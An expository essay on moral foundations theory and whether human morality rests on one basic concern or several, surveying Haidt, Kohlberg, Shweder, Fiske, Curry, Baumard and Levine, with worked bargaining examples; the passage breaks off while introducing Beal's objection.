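# Moral foundations theory and the question of whether human morality is one thing or many

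## The theory of moral foundations and the question of one value or many

In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, a theory in social psychology about where people's moral concerns come from and why they differ between cultures and political camps. They argue that people everywhere have several "moral foundations", each an innate readiness to notice and react to one kind of moral matter. Each culture builds its own morality on some or all of these foundations and can develop or suppress any of them. The usual list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which many papers call sanctity). Haidt and his colleagues hold that the foundations do not reduce to a single one, and most of the theory's critics have attacked that claim. Psychologists who think morality rests on one basic element are called monists, and those who think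 it rests on several are called pluralists.

A small theft illustrates their disagreement. In *When push comes shove loyalty trumps justice*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Walter Sowden asks readers to imagine seeing a stranger steal a smartphone from a shop. Outside, a police officer asks whether they know anything about it. Sowden then asks readers to imagine that the thief is their best friend. He and his colleagues ran ten experiments on similar dilemmas. Participants said they would protect people close to them more than strangers, and the gap grew with the seriousness of the crime. They knew the friend had done wrong, and some said they would punish the friend themselves. But they also thought that lying to the officer was best for both the friend and themselves, so part of what looks like loyalty may be self-interest. Matthew Warren,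 who edits the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, points out that participants were only predicting what they would do.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, measured the conflict between fairness and loyalty. They asked 83 people how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, to report each of seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. In a follow-up, 142 people first wrote short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice were more willing to report a relative (4.44 against 3.56), but the essays made almost no difference for strangers (5.48 against 5.37). One would expect this pattern if loyalty discourages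 reporting only when people have a tie to the offender.

Pluralists read these figures as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. But the averages also fit a monist description based only on harm, in which the thief harms the shopkeeper, the informer harms a friend, and harm to a friend counts for more.

### From one virtue to several

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field of moral psychology in the 1960s, was a monist. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the fullest early statement of the theory, quotes his conclusion that virtue is "ultimately one, not many" and that its name is justice. According to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), Kohlberg interviewed 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 about moral dilemmas, and later added younger children, girls and people from other countries. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether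 to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg used the answers to work out six stages of moral development. He thought that children advance by practising seeing a situation from other people's point of view, which he called role-taking, and that this teaches them when and why an act is fair. Respect for authority and loyalty to the group become prominent at the fourth stage. At the last two stages, a person gives them weight only as far as they serve justice, so someone who shields a thieving friend out of loyalty alone has not reached those stages.

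Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had described only one of two moralities. According to *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* in Culture and Psychology, she argued that girls and women attend more to maintaining relationships, and boys and men more to justice and individual rights. Her further claim that the ethic of care cannot be derived from the ethic of justice matters more to the dispute over monism than the sex difference does. Kohlberg eventually conceded this claim, and developmental psychologists grew comfortable with two principles. Elliot Turiel's widely cited 1983 definition covered both by defining moral judgments as those about justice, rights and welfare. He classed rules about other things, such as how to worship, as social conventions.

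The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought that this definition captured the morality of secular Western societies but missed much of morality elsewhere. From his research in Bhubaneswar, India, he concluded that people around the world base their moral judgments on up to three ethics. In the ethic of autonomy, people appeal to harm, rights and justice to protect individuals. In the ethic of community, they appeal to duty, respect and loyalty to preserve institutions. In the ethic of divinity, they appeal to purity and sin to protect what is divine in each person from degradation. Another anthropologist, Alan Fiske, proposed four "relational models" that people use to conduct and judge their relationships: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching (keeping things even) and market pricing (dealing in proportions, as with wages).

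Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Fiske and wanted to combine their schemes, but he could not, because Shweder had sorted what people say when they moralize and Fiske had sorted kinds of relationship. He then drew on a wider range of work with Joseph, who was studying how ideas of virtue vary between cultures. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) used five works: two on human universals, two on cultural variation and one on the beginnings of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that, according to these works, people or chimpanzees judge to be good or bad, and counted how many of the five mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on their own and others' research. They compared the result to taste. The tongue has only five kinds of receptor but produces a great variety of tastes, and a few "social receptors"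 may similarly underlie the world's many moralities.

This makes four concerns, although later accounts credit the article with five. Loyalty appears in a footnote, where Haidt and Joseph name an "ingroup" module as the best candidate for a fifth. In the main text they divide loyalty between two of the others: loyalty to friends rests on reciprocity, and loyalty to chiefs and generals rests on hierarchy. They therefore began by partly reducing a concern that the theory now treats as basic. The tally is also limited, because a theme's appearance in all five authors is decent evidence that it runs through moral life but hardly shows that it has its own psychological mechanism.

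### The four claims

Graham and colleagues break the theory into four claims (nativism, cultural learning, intuitionism and pluralism) and accept that the theory would have to be abandoned if any one of them failed.

Nativism is the view that the mind has some moral content from the start. Graham and colleagues define innate as "organized in advance of experience", a phrase they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus, and they stress that it does not mean fixed. In Marcus's comparison, genes write a first draft of the mind and experience revises it. In an experiment that Mineka and Cook published in 1988, young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of a plastic snake after watching a single video of an adult monkey reacting to it with fear. A video of a monkey that seemed afraid of plastic flowers did not make them afraid of the flowers. The young monkeys were ready to learn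 one fear and not the other, and the first draft of a mind might contain readiness of this kind. Graham and colleagues suspect that children are similarly quick to learn revenge from angry role models and slow to learn love of their enemies, but they argue by analogy with the monkeys and offer no comparable experiment on moral learning.

Haidt and his colleagues usually describe the innate first draft of the moral mind as a set of modules, small mental mechanisms that each handle one sort of problem. They add that a reader can reject modules and still accept the theory.

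The claim about cultural learning concerns how experience revises what is innate. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and the gods, often touching her head to the floor. By adulthood she will bow without thinking when she meets a respected politician for the first time. A girl from a secular American household may grow up with little skill in detecting rank or showing respect for it, and may well come to hold anti-authoritarian values. Both started with the same readiness. The word "foundation" comes from a comparison with stone platforms on which different peoples put up different buildings, leaving some platforms to decay. Researchers therefore cannot determine the number of foundations by studying a single society. A society without much concern for a foundation such as purity also does not refute the theory, which makes the nativist claim harder to test than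 it first looks.

The third claim, intuitionism, is older than the theory. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong. They then look for reasons, but the story rules out each one, and many end up saying that they cannot explain it but just know. Haidt argued that they had already reached their verdict through moral intuition, a quick evaluative feeling about an act or a person that arises without any awareness of having reasoned towards it. He likened the reasoning that follows to a lawyer defending a client, whereas earlier psychologists had pictured a judge seeking the truth.

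His social intuitionist model has six links. An intuition produces a judgment. The person then looks for arguments to support the judgment and presents them to other people. When these arguments persuade, they do so by triggering new intuitions in the listeners. People are also swayed by their friends' judgments, even when no argument is given. Moral judgment mostly involves these four links. The other two operate less often. A person may reason to a conclusion against a weak intuition, or may think a case over, perhaps by imagining another's position, and have a second intuition that contradicts the first. The witness to a friend's theft is probably in that last situation. Haidt thought the person could resolve the conflict by following the stronger intuition or by applying a rule. He proposed the model as a plausible alternative to the reasoning-based theories of the time, using evidence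 that came largely from outside the study of moral judgment.

The model does not specify how many kinds of intuition there are. A monist could accept all six links and hold that every intuition is ultimately a perception of harm. The fourth claim, pluralism, is that there are many kinds. Graham and colleagues support it with an argument from evolution. They reason that the mind probably contains many separate solutions to social problems, because our ancestors faced many recurrent ones and natural selection does not favor designs for being simple. Haidt had earlier turned the same idea into advice for researchers in *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, where he wrote that morality is about more than harm and fairness and that psychologists had neglected the rest.

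### The five foundations

Moral foundations theory links each foundation to a problem that human ancestors faced over a very long time and to the signs that first set off the response. The theory calls these signs the original triggers, and calls whatever sets off the response today the current triggers. The table follows Graham and colleagues' version.

| Foundation | Adaptive challenge | Original triggers | Current triggers | Emotions | Virtues |
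|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and raising children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Kindness, caring |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, deception, cooperation | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Pride in the group, rage at traitors | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
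| Authority | Forming useful relationships within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, deviant sexuality | Disgust | Chastity, piety, temperance, cleanliness |

The row for care shows how the parts connect. Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time. Mothers who quickly noticed hunger or injury in a child raised more surviving children, and over many generations this left people with an automatic link between seeing distress and wanting to help. Other people's children also trigger this response, as do animals, toys with childlike proportions, and newspaper stories about adults suffering far away. People also gossip about who helps and who hurts others, and in doing so develop words such as "kind" and "cruel".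 Kindness then becomes a virtue, which a culture may prize, as Buddhists do, or play down, as the Spartans did.

Fairness has the same kind of explanation, but a different origin. Animals that live in groups can gain by trading favours, as long as they notice cheats and stop dealing with them. On this account, a person who gets angry at a vending machine that swallows a coin is reacting to a cheat. Graham and colleagues trace loyalty to contests between coalitions. Chimpanzees also fight such contests, which became far more decisive once humans had language, weapons and tribal markers. They trace authority to the ranked societies of many primates, where an animal does better if it can handle both superiors and subordinates.

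Purity fits the pattern least well, because the original problem was not social. Human ancestors ran greater risks from parasites and disease when they came down from the trees, lived in larger groups and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. Disgust kept them away from corpses, excrement and sick people. Haidt and Joseph argue that many cultures later extended disgust into rules about food, sex, bathing and the handling of the dead, and that this explains why so much Jewish, Hindu and Islamic law deals with the body. In 2004, their example of a current trigger was taboo ideas, such as communism or racism. By 2013, the table listed immigration and deviant sexuality instead. The examples were so easily replaced that the whole column of current triggers should be read with some caution, because hostility to immigrants could just as well come from loyalty or from a belief that immigrants cause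 harm.

Researchers often sort the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are called individualizing because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they hold groups together. The grouping roughly follows Turiel's distinction between morality and convention, and some critics still hold that only care and fairness are moral in the full sense.

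### Candidates and criteria

Haidt and his colleagues have never claimed that the list is complete. In 2007 they offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could demonstrate another foundation or show that two existing ones should merge. Nobody won the full prize, which required evidence as well as an argument, but three entries earned 500 dollars each. John Jost proposed liberty, a concern that shows in people's resentment of oppressors, and Haidt later suggested it as a sixth foundation. Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed efficiency, because people react emotionally when someone wastes resources that a group needs for a common goal. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership. She had found disputes over property even among the !Kung, whom she studied, and pointed out that animals recognize and guard their territories. Honesty became another candidate after researchers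 asked people what they felt guilty about and found that they mentioned lapses of honesty more often than anything else.

Critics had complained that the original list was arbitrary because it came from reading five works. Graham and colleagues responded with five criteria for what counts as a foundation. They modelled these on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions, which some emotions meet fully and others only partly.

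1. People apply the concern to third parties, and condemn acts that have no consequences for themselves. Gossip is a good place to look.
2. Violations produce a fast, automatic feeling. When adults divide things unequally among children, the reaction often shows on the face of the child who got less within a second.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal, since a culture may suppress it. Hunter-gatherer societies count for more here than modern Western ones.
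4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, either from other primates or from children too young to have learned the concern from adults. Cultural spread alone cannot show this, because every society has also invented ways to carry water.
5. An existing evolutionary model explains how the concern gave its bearers an advantage.

Fairness meets all five criteria well, although Graham and colleagues call the evidence from other primates limited and disputed. Two of the binding foundations, authority and purity, have weaker evidence of preparedness. As of 2013, nobody had shown a concern with authority in infants, and there was no evidence of a concern with purity in infants or other primates.

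A candidate that meets the five criteria must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list. This requirement matters more to the debate between monists and pluralists than the five criteria combined, but Graham and colleagues give no procedure for applying it. Their own use of it has changed. In 2013 they rejected a separate foundation for equality because, they argued, fairness already demands equal shares when everyone has contributed equally. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, by members of the same team, reports that they have since split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). The MFQ-2, the current version of the theory's main questionnaire, therefore measures six concerns. There had also been a proposal within the team to merge loyalty with authority.

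Ownership raises a different difficulty, because the anthropologist Pascal Boyer has explained it as the outcome of two interacting evolved cognitive systems. Atari and Haidt (2023), in *Ownership is (likely to be) a moral foundation*, accept much of his account but argue that ownership still meets the criteria. A foundation can therefore have parts, as long as it is not reducible to another moral concern.

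Graham and colleagues do not insist on an exact number of foundations. They compare the question to counting planets, where astronomers had to decide which of the many objects around the sun deserved the name, and they say that they want the concerns that best help to explain moral disagreement. There may be 74 foundations or only five, they write, "but certainly more than one." This is a sensible way to treat a working list, but it means that the list itself gives very little support to the claim that the foundations are irreducible, because researchers could find it useful to list many concerns even if monism were true.

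### Five questions in the word "irreducible"

Graham and colleagues ask how many "irreducible basic elements", in Einstein's phrase, a psychologist needs to explain the moral domain. *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* criticizes the whole debate, arguing that no list of values, long or short, can explain moral life, and that psychologists should look instead to "ontological frames", roughly people's assumptions about what kinds of things exist. Even those who accept counting values use "irreducible" in different senses. The word covers at least five questions, and one can answer yes to some and no to others.

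Most monists mean that psychologists can explain one moral concern as a form of another. Sam Harris, for instance, suggests that people who condemn the desecration of a Qur'an do so because they expect harm to follow, in this world or the next. Kurt Gray and his colleagues apply this reasoning to morality in general through dyadic harm, the perception of an agent who intentionally causes suffering to a vulnerable victim. Others start from fairness or cooperation. Evidence for or against such proposals comes from experiments on judgment, which can test whether people see a victim in acts that look harmless, and from arguments about what morality evolved to do. But if monists broaden a word like "harm" to cover whatever people think is bad, the reduction becomes true by definition. Redescription can also support the binding foundations. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) observe that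 whistleblowers often report a conflict between two loyalties at different levels, where earlier research had described a conflict between loyalty and fairness. If so, some of what looks like fairness in the case of the stolen phone could be loyalty to a larger group.

Whether the concerns rest on different biological systems is a separate question, and its answer need not match the one about explanation. A bleeding wound and a humiliating remark might engage different parts of the brain although both are harms, and two distinct concerns might share the system that produces any strong feeling of disapproval. The most relevant evidence is brain scans and bodily measurements, though studies of twins, infants and other animals also help. Graham and colleagues count scans in which different moral violations activate different regions as support for pluralism, and they reject the demand that nativists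 identify particular genes or neural circuits. Both positions are defensible, but together they leave it unclear what brain evidence would count against the theory.

One can also ask whether people vary in the concerns independently, so that someone's score on care reveals little about their score on purity. Questionnaires are the best way to answer this. Researchers apply factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the answers to many questions. Comparisons between liberals and conservatives and twin studies also provide evidence. Independent variation is useful evidence that the concerns are separate, but its absence proves little, because separate things can vary together, as the lengths of a person's left and right arms do. The measure must also allow scores to vary independently. Waytz and colleagues scored their first group of participants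 partly by making them choose between a fair person and a loyal one. That suits a study of trade-offs, but a scale on which every gain for fairness is a loss for loyalty cannot show whether the two vary separately.

Another question is whether people can weigh different moral concerns on a common scale, so that a certain amount of loyalty offsets a certain amount of fairness. Two values are incommensurable if no such scale exists. The relevant evidence is how people choose when concerns conflict, especially whether they trade one concern against another consistently. Participants did give graded answers about reporting a friend, and their answers shifted when an essay made justice or loyalty more prominent. Weighing would produce this pattern, but so would the stronger of two feelings simply winning more often, so averages of this sort cannot settle the question. Writers often confuse this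 question with the one about explanation. *Moral Pluralism*, for example, defines a pluralist theory as one with several kinds of concern that do not reduce to an ultimate one, and then argues for pluralism on the ground that harm and purity seem incommensurable. But concerns that people weigh on one scale may still be different concerns, just as apples and train tickets are different things even though a shopper can compare them by price.

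The last question is whether several things ultimately matter or only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monists about value hold that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to a "supervalue" above them. No survey or brain scan can settle this directly, because people might care about five things of which only one is worth caring about, or might fail to recognize a real value. Answering the question requires philosophical argument, which may use psychological findings as premises.

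Haidt and his colleagues say that they are studying how people make moral judgments, not how people ought to make them. Haidt described the social intuitionist model this way in 2001, and Graham and colleagues call the whole project "descriptive, not normative". They also admit that some of their earlier writing blurred the line. Jost had objected that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could lend respectability to jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice. They replied that the theory concerns morality as people around the world practise it, and neither justifies nor condemns any part of it.

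## Arguments from evolution: many separate problems or one function

Pluralists and monists both appeal to evolution. Pluralists stress that human ancestors faced many different social problems. Monists point to a purpose that the solutions share, usually cooperation, and some derive all of morality from a single evolved sense of fairness.

### From many problems to many systems

Spelled out, the evolutionary argument that Graham and colleagues give for pluralism runs like this:

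1. Over millions of years, human ancestors kept facing certain social problems, such as raising helpless children and dealing with cheats.
2. The problems differed enough that a good response to one was often a bad response to another.
3. Natural selection tends to produce a specialized mechanism for each recurrent problem.
4. So the human mind probably contains several moral systems.

Graham and colleagues leave the second step largely implicit, but biology supports it well. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is what the relative gains, *c* is what the helper loses and *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for parent and child). Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that helping a non-relative can also benefit the helper if the other is likely to return the favour. These two kinds of helping call for different habits.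 Someone who trades favours should remember who has returned them and stop helping those who have not. A parent who followed that rule would stop caring for a baby, who cannot return favours, and the baby would die. According to Graham and colleagues, nearly everyone who writes about the evolution of morality already accepts that it draws on more than one innate system, and the open question is how many.

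For the third step, Graham and colleagues point to digestion, which the body divides among several organs. They suggest that any creature with one all-purpose digestive organ lost out to competitors with a more efficient design. They also borrow an argument about values from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett. Children prefer sweets to broccoli, and neither good example nor health education removes the preference. People may similarly have mechanisms that make a fair exchange pleasant and the discovery of a cheat unpleasant. Without such built-in preferences, Graham and colleagues argue, a community could teach its children any morality, including "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", and utopias would have been easier to sustain.

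The failure of utopias is evidence of some innate moral content, but a single innate sense of fairness would also make some moralities hard to teach. Specialization is only a tendency, since people use the same hands to throw, groom each other and make tools. Graham and colleagues also allow in a footnote for by-products, features that selection never favoured for their own sake.

A larger gap lies between the third step and the conclusion, which is about *moral* systems. A mother rat protects her pups, but few people would say she thinks neglect is wrong. Likewise, a person can feel disgust at an open wound without thinking that anyone has misbehaved. A monist can therefore accept that people have separate systems for parental care, rank and disgust, and still hold that people turn the resulting feelings into moral judgments in only one way, for instance by perceiving a victim. Having several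 evolved sources of feeling makes several moral systems more likely but does not guarantee them.

### Learning modules and the dispute over innateness

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" in a strict sense, for a mechanism that works in isolation from most of what a person knows and has a fixed place in the brain. Graham and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any mechanism with a specialized function, and expect such mechanisms to work together.

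Even in this loose sense, modules raise a puzzle, because nobody inherits the customs of a particular society. The cognitive anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a solution based partly on research into birdsong. Young songbirds have to learn their songs, but they come prepared to learn some sounds more easily than others. Sperber suggested that many of the modules present at or soon after birth are "learning modules", whose function is to generate more specific modules as the child develops.

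On this account, the girl in the traditional Hindu household is born with learning modules for rank and respect. Through years of bowing, she acquires a module that links a way of assessing people to bowing and to a feeling of deference. The girl from the secular American household has the same learning modules but few experiences for them to work on. As an adult she may still find it hard to call some older people by their first names, which would be a faint sign of those learning modules.

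Sperber's idea explains how an innate readiness could lead to customs that differ so much between cultures, but it does not help much in determining how many foundations there are. Graham and colleagues describe each foundation as a set of related modules, so even someone with a complete list of the modules would still have to decide how to group them.

In 2011 the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticized the theory's claim that the moral foundations are innate. They said that Haidt's use of "innate" and "module" was confused and ambiguous, and that his list of foundations looked contrived, since other candidates were just as good. They also argued that the proposed modules did not fit what neuroscientists had learned about how brains are organized and develop. They held that a claim of innateness needs support from genetics and neuroscience, and thought moral foundations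 theory had very little.

Haidt and Joseph replied the same year, and Graham and colleagues restated their main point in 2013. They say that Suhler and Churchland take "innate" to mean hardwired or insensitive to the environment, whereas the theory allows experience to revise an innate first draft and does not depend on modules.

The reply is a good answer to the demand for genes and circuits, because behaviour can be evidence of innate preparation even when its biological basis is unknown. Shepherds bred dogs to herd long before anyone knew what a gene was, and they had good reason to think that the pups inherited something. But without modules that neuroscientists could look for, the evidence for each foundation has to come from studies of infants, twins and other animals, and from comparisons between cultures. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that the list is contrived, because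 a mind could be organized in advance of experience around one moral concern as easily as around five.

### Fairness from the choice of partners

Someone can believe in modules and still be a monist. Sperber helped to develop one of the leading monist theories, which he published in 2013 with Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André as *A mutualistic approach to morality*. They argue that morality evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with and therefore had to compete to be chosen. People who offered partners too little lost them, and people who offered too much were easy to exploit. The best strategy was to share the costs and benefits of cooperation impartially, and they see the sense of fairness as an adaptation to these conditions.

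Suppose, for example, that two hunters, Ana and Ben, can bring home 10 kilos of meat together, but only 2 each if they hunt alone. Ana insists on keeping 7. Ben's 3 is still better than what he would get alone, so he has reason to accept if no one else is around. But if other hunters are willing to share equally, Ben can join one of them and get 5, and Ana is left with 2. If Ana instead keeps only 3, she never lacks partners, but she eats less than the hunters who share equally. As long as people can easily change partners, equal sharing does best.

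The standard model of bargaining, which Levine, Chater and colleagues use in *Resource-rational contractualism*, gives the same answer. The mathematician John Nash published the model in 1950. He proposed that rational bargainers will agree on the division that maximizes the product of their gains, where a gain is what someone gets beyond what they would have without a deal. If Ben receives *x* kilos, he gains *x* − 2 and Ana gains (10 − *x*) − 2, so the product is (*x* − 2)(8 − *x*). This is greatest at *x* = 5, where it equals 9. If Ana keeps 7, Ben receives 3 and the product is only 1 × 5 = 5.

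Bargaining power changes the result. If Ana could catch 6 kilos on her own, the product would be (*x* − 2)(4 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 3, and the model would predict that she keeps 7 after all. Most people would probably find this fair if Ana were the better hunter and unfair if she had simply grabbed the only good spear. Baumard, André and Sperber can explain part of this difference. In the economic game experiments they reviewed, participants who divided money or goods took account of each person's effort, talent and prior rights. Partners who can leave will insist on a return that matches what they contribute, so impartial sharing will often mean unequal shares.

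None of this requires people to calculate. Baumard and his co-authors think the safest way to get a reputation for fairness is to care about fairness for its own sake, because people who are fair only when it benefits them risk a serious mistake. The theory therefore explains a sincere moral motive by the advantage it once brought. It also applies to more than the division of goods. Under a fair arrangement for mutual aid, people would rescue one another when the need is great and the sacrifice small, and friends would owe each other more than strangers would. Loyalty could then be what people owe to those with whom they share many ventures, and someone who hesitates to report a friend for stealing a phone would be weighing one cooperative arrangement against another.

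Other concerns are harder to derive this way. A rule against eating pork doesn't divide gains between partners, although following it may signal that a person is reliable. And people with nothing to offer have no bargaining power. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this about bargaining in general, and note that many people still think the powerless have basic rights. A monist might answer that people apply a sense of fairness that evolved among partners to everyone they meet. That may be true, but parents cared for their babies before people chose hunting partners, and kin selection explains that care without any bargain.

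### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry also explains morality by cooperation, but he thinks cooperation comes in several forms. His theory, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's result depends on what others do. Curry focuses on games in which players can do better by cooperating, and different games have different solutions. He argues that people regard these solutions as morally good, and derives seven kinds of moral value from them.

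| Problem | Solution | What people value |
|---|---|---|
| Helping genetic relatives | Direct help towards kin | Care for family |
| Coordinating with others who want the same result | Form groups and follow shared conventions | Loyalty to the group |
| Trading favours over time | Help those who help in return | Reciprocity |
| Settling a conflict without a costly fight, for the stronger side | Display strength or skill | Bravery |
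| Settling a conflict without a costly fight, for the weaker side | Give way | Deference, respect |
| Dividing something that both sides claim | Compromise according to bargaining power | Fair division |
| Deciding who keeps something | Leave it with whoever had it first | Respect for property |

A standard model of animal contests helps show how bravery and deference can be forms of cooperation, even though they belong to conflicts. Two animals want some food worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. If they are evenly matched and both fight, each can expect an average of (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Both outcomes are better than −3, so both animals benefit from a way to settle the matter without fighting, such as a display of strength or a rule that whoever arrived first keeps the food.

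Curry tested the theory with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies, from more than 600 sources, for passages on the seven kinds of behaviour and noted whether people there considered the behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 evaluations they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

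The result is good evidence that people widely approve of these behaviours, but much weaker evidence that morality consists of them, because the researchers looked only for behaviours the theory predicted. A search for rules about food, sex or the treatment of the dead might have found just as many approving passages. Approval also reveals little about the psychology behind it. People in all 60 societies could value bravery and reciprocity because of two separate mechanisms, or because they see that both help the people around them.

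Curry's theory is hard to classify as monist or pluralist because it gives morality one function but seven kinds of content, and he expects people to value each kind separately. He counts reciprocity and fair division as two values where Haidt's original five foundations have one, and he adds bravery and property. His list omits purity because avoiding disease is not in itself a problem of cooperation. Both lists come from asking what problems human ancestors had to solve. If this method can produce five answers or seven, depending on how finely one divides the problems and whether disease counts, it cannot establish by itself how many moral systems people have.

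### Relationships and agreements

In 2011 Tage Rai and Alan Fiske developed Fiske's four relational models into an account of morality called relationship regulation. They argue that moral motives share one function, which is to start, maintain and repair relationships, and that each kind of relationship has its own motive. Communal sharing goes with unity, the motive to care for the group and keep it together. Authority ranking goes with hierarchy, equality matching with equality, and market pricing with proportionality.

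This makes the moral status of an act depend on the relationship in which it occurs. In an example of Fiske's, one housemate thinks of washing up as communal sharing, so whoever has time should do it, and the other thinks of it as equality matching, so they should take turns. If the first is busy and the second washed up yesterday, each will expect the other to do the dishes and will feel let down. Both care about morality, and they agree about all the facts. Rai and Fiske apply the same reasoning to honour killings and blood feuds. They hold that people who commit such violence often see it as morally required by a relationship, which makes it difficult to treat aversion to harm as the basis of everyone's morality.

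This theory is unified in that every moral motive serves to regulate relationships. But it still needs four motives, and a demand for equal shares can conflict with a demand for shares in proportion to work. Haidt's team later divided fairness in much the same way.

Levine and colleagues try to unify the psychology itself. They start from the claim that morality helps people with different interests reach arrangements that benefit all of them. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate over it, which philosophers call a contractualist ideal. Since nobody has time to do this for every decision, people use shortcuts that usually come close to what the negotiation would produce. These shortcuts are "resource-rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time, information and mental effort.

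They describe two ways of saving effort. People can settle on a general standard and reuse it instead of making a new agreement for each case. People can also work out in their heads what the others would accept, without bringing them together. For example, the rule that people wait their turn in a queue saves a great deal of argument, but someone who only wants to ask where the toilets are can usually go to the front, because everyone can imagine the others agreeing. Fishing communities have worked out informal rules of this kind by discussion, to avoid overfishing the waters they share.

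The theory explains two styles of moral thinking that psychologists often treat as rivals as shortcuts to what people would agree to. Following rules such as "do not lie" reuses an old agreement, while adding up the benefits and harms to everyone often picks out what people would accept. But both shortcuts can lead to results that people would not agree to. In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people have to divide 10 tokens, each worth one dollar to the first person and two dollars to the second. Giving all of them to the second produces the largest total, 20 dollars, but the first person has no reason to agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 5 tokens, which lowers the total to 15 dollars but raises the product of their gains from 0 to 50. Levine and colleagues think this is closer to most people's idea of a fair split, and they cite experiments in which people who worked together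 to divide resources came close to Nash's solution and considered the result fair.

This account improves on a bare claim about function by proposing mental processes that researchers can look for. It also explains why people revise moral rules when circumstances change, which a fixed list of intuitions does not. But its best evidence comes from cases where two people divide something, and one would expect bargaining to work there. It is less clear what agreement could explain the judgment that Julie and Mark did wrong, since both consented and nobody else was involved. Levine and colleagues offer a framework that unifies much of moral psychology, but they do not claim that it covers every part.

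### From one purpose to one mechanism

Levine and colleagues report wide agreement that morality serves to reconcile people's competing interests, citing Baumard, Curry and Haidt, among others. Haidt is a pluralist and Baumard a monist, so researchers who agree on this function can still disagree about how many basic concerns morality has.

Different traits can serve the same function. People keep a steady body temperature by sweating, shivering, narrowing the blood vessels in the skin and moving into the shade, and these are all distinct responses. In the same way, loyalty and fairness could both have evolved because they helped people to cooperate and still be separate concerns with separate triggers. A variety of problems also does not show that each has its own mechanism, since people use a single organ, the tongue, for tasting, swallowing and speaking.

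Natural selection has a common scale of a sort, which is how many descendants carry a gene. This doesn't mean that people weigh moral concerns on a common scale, because someone deciding whether to report a friend does not estimate how the choice will affect their number of descendants. To find out whether people weigh loyalty against fairness on one scale, researchers will have to study how they choose.

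Even if morality has one function, monism about psychology also requires evidence that a single mechanism performs it. The theory of partner choice suggests a test. If loyalty is fairness among partners, people should condemn a traitor less when the group had been cheating the traitor of a fair share, and hardly at all when the traitor owed the group nothing. If they condemn the traitor just as strongly in these cases, loyalty has some force independent of fairness. The argument from separate problems suggests that condemnation would remain just as strong, but it does not rule out a shared mechanism either. Both evolutionary arguments are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them.

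*Questioning origins*, a discussion of theories about how morality evolved, finds a strong tendency towards pluralism among them, but it uses the word for several positions. Michael Tomasello thinks that morality evolved in several steps, one of them more important than the rest. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give equal weight to helpful behaviour, emotions and cognitive abilities. Others think that what counts as morality depends on the interests of whoever is studying it. These are mostly claims about the abilities that make morality possible, rather than about what moral judgments concern. A person might need empathy, memory and reasoning to make any moral judgment, even if all moral judgments were about fairness.

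### Beal's objection to counting values

Bree Beal thinks monists and pluralists are both counting the wrong things. In *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* (2020), Beal proposed starting from "ontological frames" instead of values. In *Cognition in moral space* (2021), Beal and Gogia explain that these frames define who or what counts as a moral subject or a moral object, and the proper relation between the two.

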